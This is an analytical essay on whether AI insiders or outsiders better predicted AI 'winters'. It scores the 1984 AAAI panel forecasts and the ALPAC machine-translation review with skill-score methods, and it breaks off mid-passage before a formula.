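# Insiders and outsiders as forecasters of AI stagnation

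## What counts as an insider, an outsider and a correct forecast of stagnation?

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence research, and interest in it, fall sharply after high expectations. The phrase is modeled on "nuclear winter" and dates from about 1984, when a panel of researchers discussed the danger at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Since the 1960s, working researchers, people who had left the field, scientists whom governments asked to assess it, philosophers and journalists have predicted that AI would stall. A stall forecast is any statement that AI's capabilities, funding or commercial use will stop growing, or shrink, within a period that the forecaster states or implies.

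Insiders know what AI programs can do, but their salaries and reputations depend on the field's promise, so there seem to be reasons both to trust and to distrust their forecasts. Past forecasts can help show how far to trust insiders, but they have to be classified first. This is hard because historians disagree about when AI stalled, several well-known forecasters belonged to more than one camp, and a forecast can be right about funding but wrong about what machines could do.

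### The two busts, and the dispute over the first

In the usual history, AI has had two busts. Its pioneers made ambitious predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. When results fell short, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the US military agency that paid for most AI research, cut its support in the first half of the 1970s. The British government cut its own after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Funding returned in the early 1980s. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recounts that the new enthusiasm came with expert systems (programs that applied hand-written rules from human specialists), Japan's Fifth Generation computing project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative, which was a response to the Japanese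 project. That boom collapsed from 1987, and the slump lasted into the early 1990s. Since about 2012 neural networks, programs that learn from examples, have driven a third rise, which was still under way in 2026. *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on game-playing programs, gives the same outline of two winters and then a summer "that we are still enjoying".

Hardly anyone disputes the second bust, but the first is more contested. Nilsson (2009), in *Boomtimes*, counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years for AI, which covers most of the supposed first winter. Nilsson was an AI researcher, at the research institute SRI and then at Stanford. He concedes that the Lighthill report and the Mansfield Amendment, a law that tied DARPA's money to military missions, caused difficulties for basic research. But he writes that the promise of useful applications kept up overall funding from government and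 industry.

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh denies outright that the first winter happened. His main evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, though, and Haigh allows that any slowdown in DARPA funding hurt most at the few prominent laboratories that had relied on large grants with few conditions. In an interview quoted in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), the AI scientist Hans Moravec remembered DARPA cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". Both accounts can be true, since a few leading laboratories could lose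 much of their income while the number of people interested in AI went on rising.

Other sources date the AI winters differently. In *A Brief History of AI*, Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) trace the first winter to funding cuts in the late 1960s and say that it lasted until the 1980s and that the second ended in the mid-1990s. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh counts only one real winter, which began in the late 1980s and lasted two decades. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) notes that Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky spoke of a 1970s winter, while James Hendler spoke of a 1980s one.

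Garvey observes that AI insiders and developers wrote most of the field's histories, and Haigh adds that people from the most visible laboratories were the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs. The record used to check insiders' forecasts therefore comes largely from insiders themselves. The safest course is to count the mid-1970s bust only as a bust in research funding, at leading American laboratories and in Britain, and to mention the objection to counting it wherever a forecaster's score depends on that bust.

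### Degrees of distance

An insider is someone who, at the time of the forecast, builds or studies AI systems or runs the programme that funds them. An outsider judges AI without having worked on it. Many forecasters fit neither description well, so a scale with several positions works better than two categories.

| Place on the scale | Relation to the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working practitioner | Builds or studies AI systems | Drew McDermott, Yale professor, in 1984 |
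| Programme manager | Runs a programme that pays for AI research | Ron Ohlander of DARPA, in 1984 |
| Rival practitioner | Does AI research, and judges an approach that he or she does not work on | Marvin Minsky on neural networks, in 1969 |
| Former practitioner | Worked in AI, left, then judged it | Terry Winograd, who wrote a famous language program in 1971 and later turned to software design |
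| Commissioned reviewer | Gives a verdict at a funder's request | James Lighthill, in 1973 |
| Philosopher | Argues about what machines can and cannot do | Hubert Dreyfus, in 1965 |
| Journalist | Reports on the field for the public | M. Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* magazine, in 1984 |

Technical knowledge falls roughly from the top of the scale to the bottom, but the forecaster's stake in the answer doesn't follow that order. A programme manager who has committed a budget to AI has about as much reason to hope for progress as the researchers who spend it. A practitioner of a rival approach understands the technical details but may gain if the other approach loses its funding. Former practitioners keep their knowledge and no longer draw the salary, but some of them left because of doubts they later published. Any difference in forecasts that arose this way would be a selection effect, meaning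 that it came from who joins or leaves a group and not from how membership affects judgement.

One person can also have more than one role. J.C.R. Licklider taught at MIT, worked for a military contractor, and then became the first director of the ARPA office that funded computing research. He later went back to MIT to run an ARPA-funded project, then returned to ARPA for a second term. Schank was a Yale professor with a new software company when he spoke at the AAAI meeting in 1984.

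Minsky is harder to classify. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book that proved strict limits on the perceptron, the simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had built in the late 1950s. By then Minsky favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, so he judged the perceptron as a rival. Yet he had built a neural-network machine as a student in 1950, and that early work was why he was invited to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the name "artificial intelligence", according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Minsky was therefore both a former practitioner and a rival on neural networks, and clearly an insider on symbolic AI. Whether a forecaster counts as an insider depends on the subject of the forecast as well as its date.

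The scale also doesn't measure how someone reasons. Forecasters take the inside view when they work from the details of the case at hand, and the outside view when they ask how similar cases turned out. Insiders can take the outside view. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, did so in 1982 when he told *Fortune* magazine he feared a fad would end in great disappointment, "as happened before" (reprinted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). A philosopher outside the field takes the inside view when arguing from the workings of one particular program.

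### Four questions to ask of a forecast

To score a stall forecast one has to know what was to stall, by when, how confident the forecaster was, and for what reason.

Whether a forecast of stagnation was correct depends on what it said would stall, because capability, research funding and commercial use need not move together. After the expert-system boom ended, investors stopped backing AI start-ups, grants became harder to win, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to *Between the Booms*. AI's capabilities kept improving during those years. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a way to train neural networks with several layers in 1986. Ten years later a network from Bell Labs was reading the digits on bank cheques, and by the end of the 1990s a home computer could take usable dictation of continuous speech. Someone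 who predicted in 1985 that AI was about to collapse would have been right about its funding and sales but wrong about its capabilities.

The name "AI" also makes stagnation harder to measure. IBM's speech researchers did not think of their work as AI, and rule-based business software continued through the 1990s as "business logic", so a measure based on the label will show a deeper slump than one based on the techniques. In the 1970s, AI had hardly any products on the market, so there was little commercial use to stall. By the early 1980s, people were excited mainly about commercial use. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of those years was about narrow expert systems, not machines with general human-level intelligence. A forecast made in 1965 that AI would disappoint was therefore a claim about the limits of machine thought, while the same forecast made in 1984 was quite possibly about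 the software business.

Many forecasts about the pace of AI had no usable date. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, told a reporter that the goal needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". The upper limit was so distant that nobody alive at the time could live to see the forecast proved too optimistic.

Confidence is missing even more often. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 42% of those who answered expected adult human-level intelligence in computers to take more than fifty years. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody asked them how sure they were. Even when forecasters did state their confidence, later retellings can omit it. Drew McDermott's 1984 "AI Winter" scenario was a worst case set five years ahead, and he said he did not think it very likely, according to the panel transcript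 published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

A forecaster's reason matters because people can be right by accident. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, ruled out machine intelligence. Early AI did fall far short of its makers' promises, but largely because methods that worked on toy problems failed on large ones, which has nothing to do with Gödel. So Taube gets some credit for his doubts but very little for his argument. Where a forecaster left one of the four questions unanswered, the entry should be left blank, not filled in with hindsight.

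### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a forecast stall that happened, and a false alarm is one that did not. A miss is a stall that nobody in the group forecast or, in one person's record, a stall that person did not forecast. Most of the confusion comes from the fourth case, a quiet period in which the forecaster correctly expected no stall.

The seventy years from 1956 to 2026 divide into fourteen five-year windows. On the usual timeline, busts began in two of them, one in the mid-1970s and one in the late 1980s. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI and predicted "no bust" at the start of every window would be right 12 times out of 14, or 86% of the time, but would miss both busts. The table compares that record with three other hypothetical ones.

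| Forecaster | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Right calls | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no bust" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 0 |
| Always says "bust" | 2 | 0 | 12 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 0 |
| Calls two busts, one of them rightly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 0.42 |
| Calls six busts, two of them rightly | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 of 14 (71%) | 0.36 |

Suppose there are two busts and forecasters are scored by the percentage of their forecasts that are correct. Someone who predicts two busts and gets one right scores the same as someone who never predicts any. Someone who predicts both busts but also raises four false alarms scores lower than either.

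Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the 1880s. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts in 1884, 100 of which called for a tornado, and claimed an accuracy of 95.6 to 98.6%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) explains that his measure was the percentage of correct forecasts, counting both "tornado" and "no tornado". A critic soon pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored about 98%, compared with 96.6% for Finley's forecasts overall.

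One remedy is to subtract what luck would have produced. The last column of the table gives the Heidke skill score, which weather services use for this purpose:

skill = (R − E) / (N − E)

N is the number of calls, R is the number of right ones, and E is the number that someone who called "bust" equally often would get right by chance. For the forecaster with two "bust" calls and one hit, chance gives 2 × 2 / 14 = 0.29 hits and 12 × 12 / 14 = 10.29 correct "no bust" calls, so E is about 10.57 and the skill is (12 − 10.57) / (14 − 10.57), or 0.42. A perfect record scores 1, and anyone who always gives the same answer scores 0. Finley still shows some skill, since CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives his improvement over chance as 36%.

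These scores are fragile because there were only two busts, and a single hit is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who picks two of the fourteen windows at random has a 25 in 91 chance (about 27%) of hitting at least one bust. If ten people each do this independently, the chance that at least one of them hits a bust is about 96%. Later writers will remember anyone who succeeded and forget the others, along with the successful forecaster's own false alarm.

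The dispute over the 1970s affects forecasters' scores. If we exclude the first winter, as Haigh would, a forecaster who always predicts "no bust" is right 13 times in 14, or 93%, and anyone credited with foreseeing that slump has a false alarm instead of a hit.

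## What did the 1984 AAAI panel predict, and was it right?

The bust of the late 1980s is a better test of a forecaster than the one in the 1970s, because historians agree much more about it. About three years before it began, a six-person panel at the AAAI's annual meeting in Austin, Texas, discussed whether expectations of AI had climbed so high that they would end in disaster. Four of the panelists were university researchers, one managed AI funding at DARPA and one was a journalist. In the transcript, which *AI Magazine* printed in September 1985, only one panelist says he expects a disaster, and the chairman, whose description of such a disaster became famous, says he doesn't expect one. Later writers nevertheless often treat the session as a prophecy.

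### The boom they were worried about

Expert systems had turned AI into a business. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor or a geologist, and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. The engineer tested the rules on sample cases, traced each mistake to a rule, and asked the specialist how to correct that rule. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules. It contained no knowledge of any particular subject, so a company could sell it as a "shell" for customers to fill with their own rules. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led this approach, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM.

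The commercial showpiece was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). R1 worked out which components the factory needed to assemble for each customer's order. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC claimed that R1 and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year.

Governments paid for much of the rest. Japan announced its ten-year, $500 million Fifth Generation project in 1981. According to Garvey, Feigenbaum praised it in a keynote speech in Tokyo, then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. His 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck called for a national response. The Japanese had no plans to make commercial products, but the warning prompted a response. Within months the United States had a research consortium of thirteen companies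 and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, billion-dollar programme. The European Community followed with $1.5 billion over five years, and Britain with $500 million. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites estimates of about $1 billion in private investment in 1985 alone.

By 1984 the AAAI meeting had begun to feel like a trade show. In *Machinery of the Mind*, Johnson (1984) describes John McCarthy squinting at a terminal in the exhibition hall, where companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were demonstrating their products. But by Senator's count, the number of research papers in the expert-systems category fell from 19 in 1983 to six in 1984.

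### What each speaker expected

Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, chaired the session. (John McDermott, the designer of R1, was also on the panel.) Drew McDermott had already criticised his own field in 1976, when he mocked colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", because the names could fool the programmers themselves. In 1984 he had the same stake as any professor whose field depends on grants.

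He began with the unease he sensed among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years, then sketched a worst case for 1989. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its self-driving vehicles did not work. Japan's Fifth Generation project would lead nowhere, and the government would immediately get out of computing. Every start-up would fail. Texas Instruments, the oil-services company Schlumberger and all the other big firms would lose interest. Funding would vanish for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurry to rename their projects.

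He added that he did not expect this, "nor even a milder version of it", but raised it because he wanted researchers to prevent it through self-discipline and by educating the public. He said that "some" called such a collapse the "AI Winter", and that someone had already asked him whether a nuclear winter was what happened when funding for nuclear weapons ran out. Muehlhauser writes that AI researchers introduced the term "AI Winter" at this panel, but McDermott's wording implies that people were already using it. McDermott didn't say who coined it.

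Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the one who forecast disaster. He researched how to get computers to understand language and told the audience he didn't much believe in expert systems, so he was judging a rival approach. He had also just started an educational software company, and he cheerfully admitted that its products contained no AI. His former student Robert Wilensky had asked him whether doomsday was coming, and Schank had said yes. Wilensky replied that it had already arrived, because the conference had no content.

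That conversation was about science. Schank feared that young researchers would take well-paid jobs building products and that nobody would be left to work on the hard problems. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. But Schank also explained how the money could disappear, in four steps:

1. Large companies, among them Schlumberger, Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Texas Instruments and Exxon, set up AI groups. There are too few trained people to go round, so they staff the groups with employees who have often learned AI from a book.
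2. The groups produce less than their companies expected.
3. The companies' presidents decide that they have wasted millions, and tell officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above ARPA's own managers.
4. Government support for AI falls.

Schank left his listeners to infer the last step, though he had just said that big business decides what is "in" and "out" in government. He gave no date, and he acknowledged that the corporate staff might be perfectly good but need more years than anyone had expected.

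Schank admitted that he had missed a forecast of his own. Ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in a decade. He now thought that even fifty years might not be enough, but he did not list the promises, so that forecast can't be scored.

Ron Ohlander managed AI research money at DARPA, which ran the Strategic Computing Initiative. He set out four possible futures, from continued growth to McDermott's winter, and picked a mild one. He expected a "shakeout" among the makers of AI machines and the expert-system companies, and he thought many projects would fail, but that enough important ones would succeed to keep people interested. He expected government money to hold steady and probably grow. He listed new AI efforts in the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and said the people running them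 were level-headed.

He argued partly from experience. He had spent about three years at a naval procurement command, where practically every computing project he looked at had run into trouble, but the government had kept buying because some succeeded. This outside view gave him reason not to worry.

Someone in the audience then asked about DARPA's speech-understanding programme of the early 1970s, which the agency had cut back sharply after people judged it a failure. Ohlander had not been there, but he had asked colleagues about it. He thought DARPA had sacrificed the programme to "new things" that people wanted to do, while most of its AI work survived. He said the chances of something similar happening again were "nil", because the agency now strongly supported AI and its director was enthusiastic.

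B. Chandrasekaran, of Ohio State University, introduced himself as one of the few academics not in business. He expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink and become less fragile without bursting. He compared AI with biotechnology, whose companies had made incredible claims five years earlier and had not gone bust. He thought useful programs would be about 10% AI and 90% everything else, and that commercial work might eventually separate from research, to the benefit of both. He expected the next four or five years to be among the most exciting in AI research. Like Schank, he saw a danger that the field would be blamed when people without the skill to analyse expert knowledge built bad systems.

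The printed text of Chandrasekaran's remarks looks garbled in places. Just after he argues that people put far too much faith in simple programs, the text has him say that the problem "isn't" underestimation, when his argument plainly requires "is". Elsewhere it has "big theories" being mistaken for strong ones, where he presumably said "weak theories", a phrase he uses repeatedly. It is therefore risky to rest a forecast on a single word of this transcript. The word "dusk" is fairly reliable, because the sentences around it, about the smaller bubble and the biotech companies, fit it. Drew McDermott's disclaimer is reliable too, because a stray "not" could not account for "nor even a milder version", or for the "but" with which he goes on to say that people were nervous all the same.

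John McDermott had a bigger stake in expert systems than anyone else on the panel. He had built the most famous one and founded the Carnegie Group, a company that sold expert-system tools and services. He questioned the session's assumption that disappointed people withdraw their money. Customers might overrate what the programs could do, think a one-day course was enough to learn to build them, expect every project to succeed, or expect the finished program never to make a mistake. In each case, he argued, they would realize their mistake and carry on, because they would still have got something useful.

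An audience member asked him to name successful expert systems other than R1. He listed several, including the Drilling Advisor and some newer programs at DEC, but admitted that for those outside DEC he was relying on what others had told him. He said the list would be much longer in a few more years.

M. Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* did not depend on AI funding, but he did need researchers to talk to him. He had spent part of that week at a seminar where he had to raise the public's ideas of what a teaching machine could do. He said ordinary people believed vaguely in great things but expected little when it came to specifics. He thought that the excitement in the press would pass and that the problem might be smaller than researchers feared.

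A mathematician in the audience, whom the transcript does not name, also made a forecast. He said that high-technology fields go through booms and busts. In the early 1960s American universities could not produce enough mathematics PhDs, and by the end of the decade many of those PhDs could not find jobs in mathematics. Aerospace and engineering had had similar cycles. He thought AI was in a boom "with a potential bust coming", after which the field would survive and grow, although some of the people in the room would lose their places in it. He jokingly advised them to call themselves computer scientists or, in five, seven or ten years, mathematicians. Those numbers were his guess at when mathematics would need people again, not at when the AI bust would come.

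One of the few business people still in the room disagreed. He worked for one of the 50 largest American companies and said that steady demand for modest applications would flatten the cycle. He conceded that the four members of his AI group knew very little AI. They were already replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI" altogether. Schank said he wished he could check on them in two years.

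### How a worst case became a prediction

The most widespread version of the story attributes the panel's warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky. *This week in The History of AI*, a post on AIWS.net, credits the two men with warning of a second AI winter at the 1984 meeting and adds that their prediction came true three years later. Copies of the Wikipedia article *AI winter* from October 2014 and February 2024 both describe them warning business. The article cites page 203 of Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI for its account of the meeting, so Crevier's book is probably the source.

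Minsky was not on the panel. His name comes up once in the transcript, when Waldrop mentions that Minsky had been at the same seminar in New York state earlier that week. He could still have given a warning in Austin, because most of the people who spoke from the floor are anonymous and he may have said something elsewhere at the conference. But a simpler explanation for the claim that he did is a 1984 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, which paired Minsky and Schank as sceptics who thought that expert systems relied on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Someone could easily have misremembered that pairing as part of the meeting.

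The encyclopedia article also changes the warning itself. In its account, Schank and Minsky described a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, causes a severe cut in funding and ends serious research. But Schank told the panel that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant", and his chain reaction ran through company presidents. A later revision of the article replaced Minsky with John McDermott. McDermott was on the panel, unlike Minsky, but he had argued against the warning.

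Drew McDermott's worst-case scenario came to be read as a prediction mostly because it was quoted with cuts. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* opens with it and says that a new winter set in about five years after his "warning". The quotation omits the words "worst case scenario", stops before McDermott says he thinks it unlikely, and presents a worry he attributed to other researchers as his own. McDermott's scenario had the Strategic Computing Initiative collapsing, but Mitchell substitutes "[funding]", which is closer to what happened. She also drops, without marking the omission, the sentence about the Fifth Generation and Japan, which contained one of the items that most clearly failed to come true. Mitchell is right that McDermott was warning his colleagues, but she also says he was writing about a cyclical pattern, and in the transcript it is the mathematician who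 talks about cycles.

Other writers quote McDermott more carefully but are still careless in their conclusions. Haigh quotes the worst case at length and mentions that McDermott thought it unlikely, but then says it was happening "just as described" by the end of the decade. Muehlhauser quotes the opening and closing sentences and replaces everything between them, including the disclaimer, with an ellipsis. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* keeps the phrase "worst case" and concludes that events followed it almost exactly, though in three years instead of five.

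Garvey writes that after the Fifth Generation project disappointed, many Americans claimed to have known all along that it was no threat. He contrasts an alarmed 1982 letter by David Brandin, then president of the ACM, with the sober assessment in a book Brandin co-wrote five years later. The panel transcript is therefore a better guide to what insiders expected in 1984 than what they said after the bust.

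### What happened after 1984

The first market to collapse was for Lisp machines, in 1987. These workstations ran Lisp, the programming language of most AI research, unusually fast. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Incorporated, Texas Instruments and Xerox made them, and had sold perhaps 7,000 in all by 1988. Senator explains that makers of general-purpose workstations, such as Sun and Apollo, had far more customers, and the specialised machines could not keep up. Symbolics later went bankrupt, and by the early 1990s Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the field. This was bad for investors in AI, but it doesn't show that customers had lost faith in AI programs, since they could now run the same programs on cheaper machines.

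Expert-system companies declined more slowly. Their shells were hard to sell because acquiring the knowledge was the expensive part, and customers wanted programs that already contained it. But the four best-known firms lasted well beyond 1989. The British company Logica bought the Carnegie Group in 1998, and Inference Corporation was sold in 1999. Teknowledge stopped operating sometime between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

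The systems were also expensive to maintain. According to Haigh, DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems by 1989, and few other companies could afford that, particularly when a shortage of specialists had raised wages. He compares expert systems with relational databases, which also moved from university and corporate laboratories to start-ups in those years but became standard in business.

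DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had spent about $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions by 1985. At the end of 1987 the agency abandoned its showpiece, a self-driving land vehicle. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that year and thought little of expert systems, cut AI funding deeply, and the initiative stopped new spending on AI in 1988. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. The agency's leaders moved the money to high-performance computing and, according to the programme's historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, swept Strategic Computing "under the carpet". Speech recognition did well, though, and the vehicle work that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving research.

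Japan's Fifth Generation ran for its full ten years and ended in 1992 without commercial success. Garvey points out that Americans called it a failure but didn't scrutinise their own programme as closely. He quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who thought that programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

Companies kept using expert systems. By 1988 DEC had 40 at work, and DuPont had 100 in use and another 500 in development, saving it an estimated $10 million a year. In 1989 the AAAI started a separate conference that accepted only applications already in use. Senator counted 159 papers from its first eight years, 1989 to 1996, of which 37 had "expert" in the title and 30 had "knowledge". The yearly number of papers fell from 30 to 18. The counts show that businesses were still putting AI programs into service in the middle of the winter, but they don't measure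 how many systems were running, since a committee chose the papers and many rule-based programs had neither word in their titles. Rule processing also spread into ordinary software, such as Oracle's database system.

The term "artificial intelligence" fell out of favour more than the techniques did. Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, recalls being advised to leave the term off her job applications. Usama Fayyad, who finished his in 1991, remembered that no company would hire anyone who had worked in AI. According to Haigh, no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, from 1995 to 2010. Haigh also notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

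### Scoring the worst case

McDermott's scenario contains eight separate claims, all with a deadline of 1989.

| Claim | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA dropped its land vehicle at the end of 1987 | Yes |
| Strategic Computing collapses | DARPA cut the AI work and moved money to high-performance computing, but speech research prospered | Partly |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere | It ended in 1992 without commercial success | Yes, but late |
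| Japan immediately gets out of computing | The government funded the project to its planned end | No |
| Every start-up fails | Most Lisp machine makers did; the best-known expert-system firms lasted at least nine years beyond the deadline | No |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Texas Instruments left by the early 1990s; DEC still had 59 people maintaining expert systems in 1989 | Partly |
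| No money for anything connected with AI | DARPA made deep cuts; money continued for specific applications such as image understanding and planning | Partly |
| Everybody renames their projects | Many researchers avoided the term by about 1990 | Largely yes |

If we count each "partly" or late "yes" as half a point and the last row as one point, the scenario scores four out of eight. That is respectable for a sketch that gave a date, but events did not match it "almost exactly".

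The score also helps in judging the two halves of McDermott's disclaimer separately. He was right that the worst case was unlikely, since so many things had to go wrong at once. If each of the eight claims had had a 70% chance of coming true, and they had been independent, the chance of all eight would have been about 6%. One failure made others more likely, so the true figure would have been higher, but still low. He was wrong about the milder version, since the field did go through one.

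It is harder to say how wrong McDermott was, because he gave no number. By 1984 AI had existed for 28 years and had been through one bust, which implies about an 18% chance of a bust in any five-year period. If Haigh is right that the first winter never happened, there had been none. A careful forecaster with only that history would also have said "not very likely". But McDermott had other evidence, including the state of the exhibition hall, and he had described the risk better than anyone else in the room.

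### Scoring the speakers

The table counts a forecast as a hit if the speaker expected the bust in funding and commercial interest that began around 1987, and as a miss otherwise.

| Speaker | Job and stake | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott | Yale professor; needed research grants | Neither the worst case nor a milder one is likely | Miss |
| Roger Schank | Yale professor with a software company; doubted expert systems | Doomsday is coming, through failed corporate AI groups | Hit, with no date |
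| Ron Ohlander | DARPA programme manager | Firms will go under; government money will hold or grow | Hit on firms, miss on government |
| B. Chandrasekaran | Ohio State researcher, not in business | A "dusk", with a smaller bubble | Partial hit, too mild |
| John McDermott | Designer of R1; founded an expert-system company | Disappointed customers will not withdraw; more systems will succeed | Miss on money, right about use |
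| M. Mitchell Waldrop | Journalist at *Science* | Inflated expectations may matter less than researchers fear | Miss, loosely worded |
| Mathematician in the audience | No evident stake in AI | A bust may be coming, as in other fields; AI will survive | Hit, hedged, with no date |
| Visitor from a Fortune 50 company | Worked with a four-person AI group | Steady demand will flatten the cycle | Miss |

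Eight panellists are too few to support a general rule about insiders, and their predictions were not independent because they had heard one another speak. The two most clearly correct predictions came from a researcher who doubted the fashionable approach and a man in another field. Ohlander and John McDermott were both close to the work, and each was right about the part he knew best. Ohlander predicted that machine makers and software companies would fail, and John McDermott predicted that the list of working systems would grow. Both were wrong about what other people would do with their money.

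John McDermott's case is more instructive because he reasoned carefully from a true premise. Customers did get useful programs, and investment collapsed anyway. He had asked whether users would be satisfied, but investors had paid for rapid growth and DARPA had paid for military machines, so both could spend their money elsewhere without being dissatisfied with expert systems.

### Was Schank right for the reason he gave?

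The first two steps of Schank's mechanism hold up fairly well. Haigh says the expert-system market collapsed because most companies struggled to build the skills they needed to use the software. Schank and Chandrasekaran had both feared something close to this.

But bad training was only part of the problem. Expert systems gave unreliable answers near the limits of their knowledge, could not learn, and were expensive to update whenever the world changed. DEC, which had some of the best-trained people in the business, ended up with 59 of them doing maintenance. Senator adds that expert systems often solved only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed illness well did little for doctors, who spend most of their time on other things. Better staff could not have fixed that, so even a company that followed Schank's advice might have been disappointed.

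None of the accounts of DARPA's cuts mentions the third step, company presidents complaining to the Secretary of Defense. They describe a land vehicle that did not live up to its promises, a tighter federal budget, a new head of the computing office with a low opinion of expert systems, and leaders who preferred supercomputers. Some executives may have complained privately, and the mood in industry may have made the cuts easier, but the decision seems to have come from inside the agency. Corporate and government funding probably fell together because both had gone into the same disappointing technology, not because one fall caused the other.

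Schank deserves credit for the correct prediction and for about half of the explanation. Of the speakers in Austin, Ohlander best explained the other half when he said that DARPA had cut speech research in the 1970s because people at the agency had found new things they wanted to do. In the late 1980s, the new thing was high-performance computing. Ohlander's forecast of "nil" was correct only in the narrowest sense, since the speech programme itself survived this time. The enthusiasm at the top that had reassured him ended when the people who felt it left their jobs.

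## How accurate were the reviewers whom governments commissioned?

Jacob Schwartz's low opinion of expert systems mattered because he ran the DARPA office that paid for much of American AI research. Governments had acted on sceptical verdicts at least twice before. In 1966 a committee told three American agencies that it saw no prospect of useful machine translation, and in 1973 the British research council published a mathematician's harsh survey of AI. Funding fell after all three judgements, but that doesn't show they were accurate, because a reviewer who controls a budget, or advises someone who does, can bring about part of what he predicts. Each reviewer's claims about what machines could do should therefore be scored separately from what happened to funding.

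### ALPAC and machine translation

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on machine translation, mostly from Russian into English, for about ten years. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), was only 34 pages long without the appendices.

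Half of the committee's final six members had worked on machine translation or AI. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, identifies David Hays of the RAND Corporation and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard as former machine-translation researchers who had lost faith in the work. Alan Perlis did research in AI. The other three were Pierce, the psychologist John Carroll and the linguist Eric Hamp; a second linguist had resigned. By ALPAC's count, Harvard had received about $1.26 million in grants for machine translation, the last of them two months after the committee first met. Hays and Oettinger had worked on the technology themselves, but there was a selection effect, because researchers who still believed in machine translation took part only as witnesses.

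ALPAC defined machine translation as producing a useful translation from machine-readable text with no human translator or editor. It concluded that, by this definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It thought sudden success was possible but very unlikely, and it gave no date.

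ALPAC's evidence was fairly good. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown University's project still needed human editors to produce useful output, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. In a test with physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of the same passage on space biology. One system printed every possible meaning, describing space flights as "momentary/transitory/short", and another translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

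ALPAC compared these passages with sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which read much better. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, and that two of the four newer systems were still prototypes, which ALPAC didn't mention.

ALPAC also asked whether machine translation saved money. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on machine translation with human editing. Its staff translators cost $40 and its contractors $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to part-time specialists, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. A Russian text has about 35% more words in English, so that was equivalent to $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, still the cheapest of the four.

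Leaving out the editors made machine translation cheaper, but readers then had to struggle with the result. ALPAC put the trade-off in a formula:

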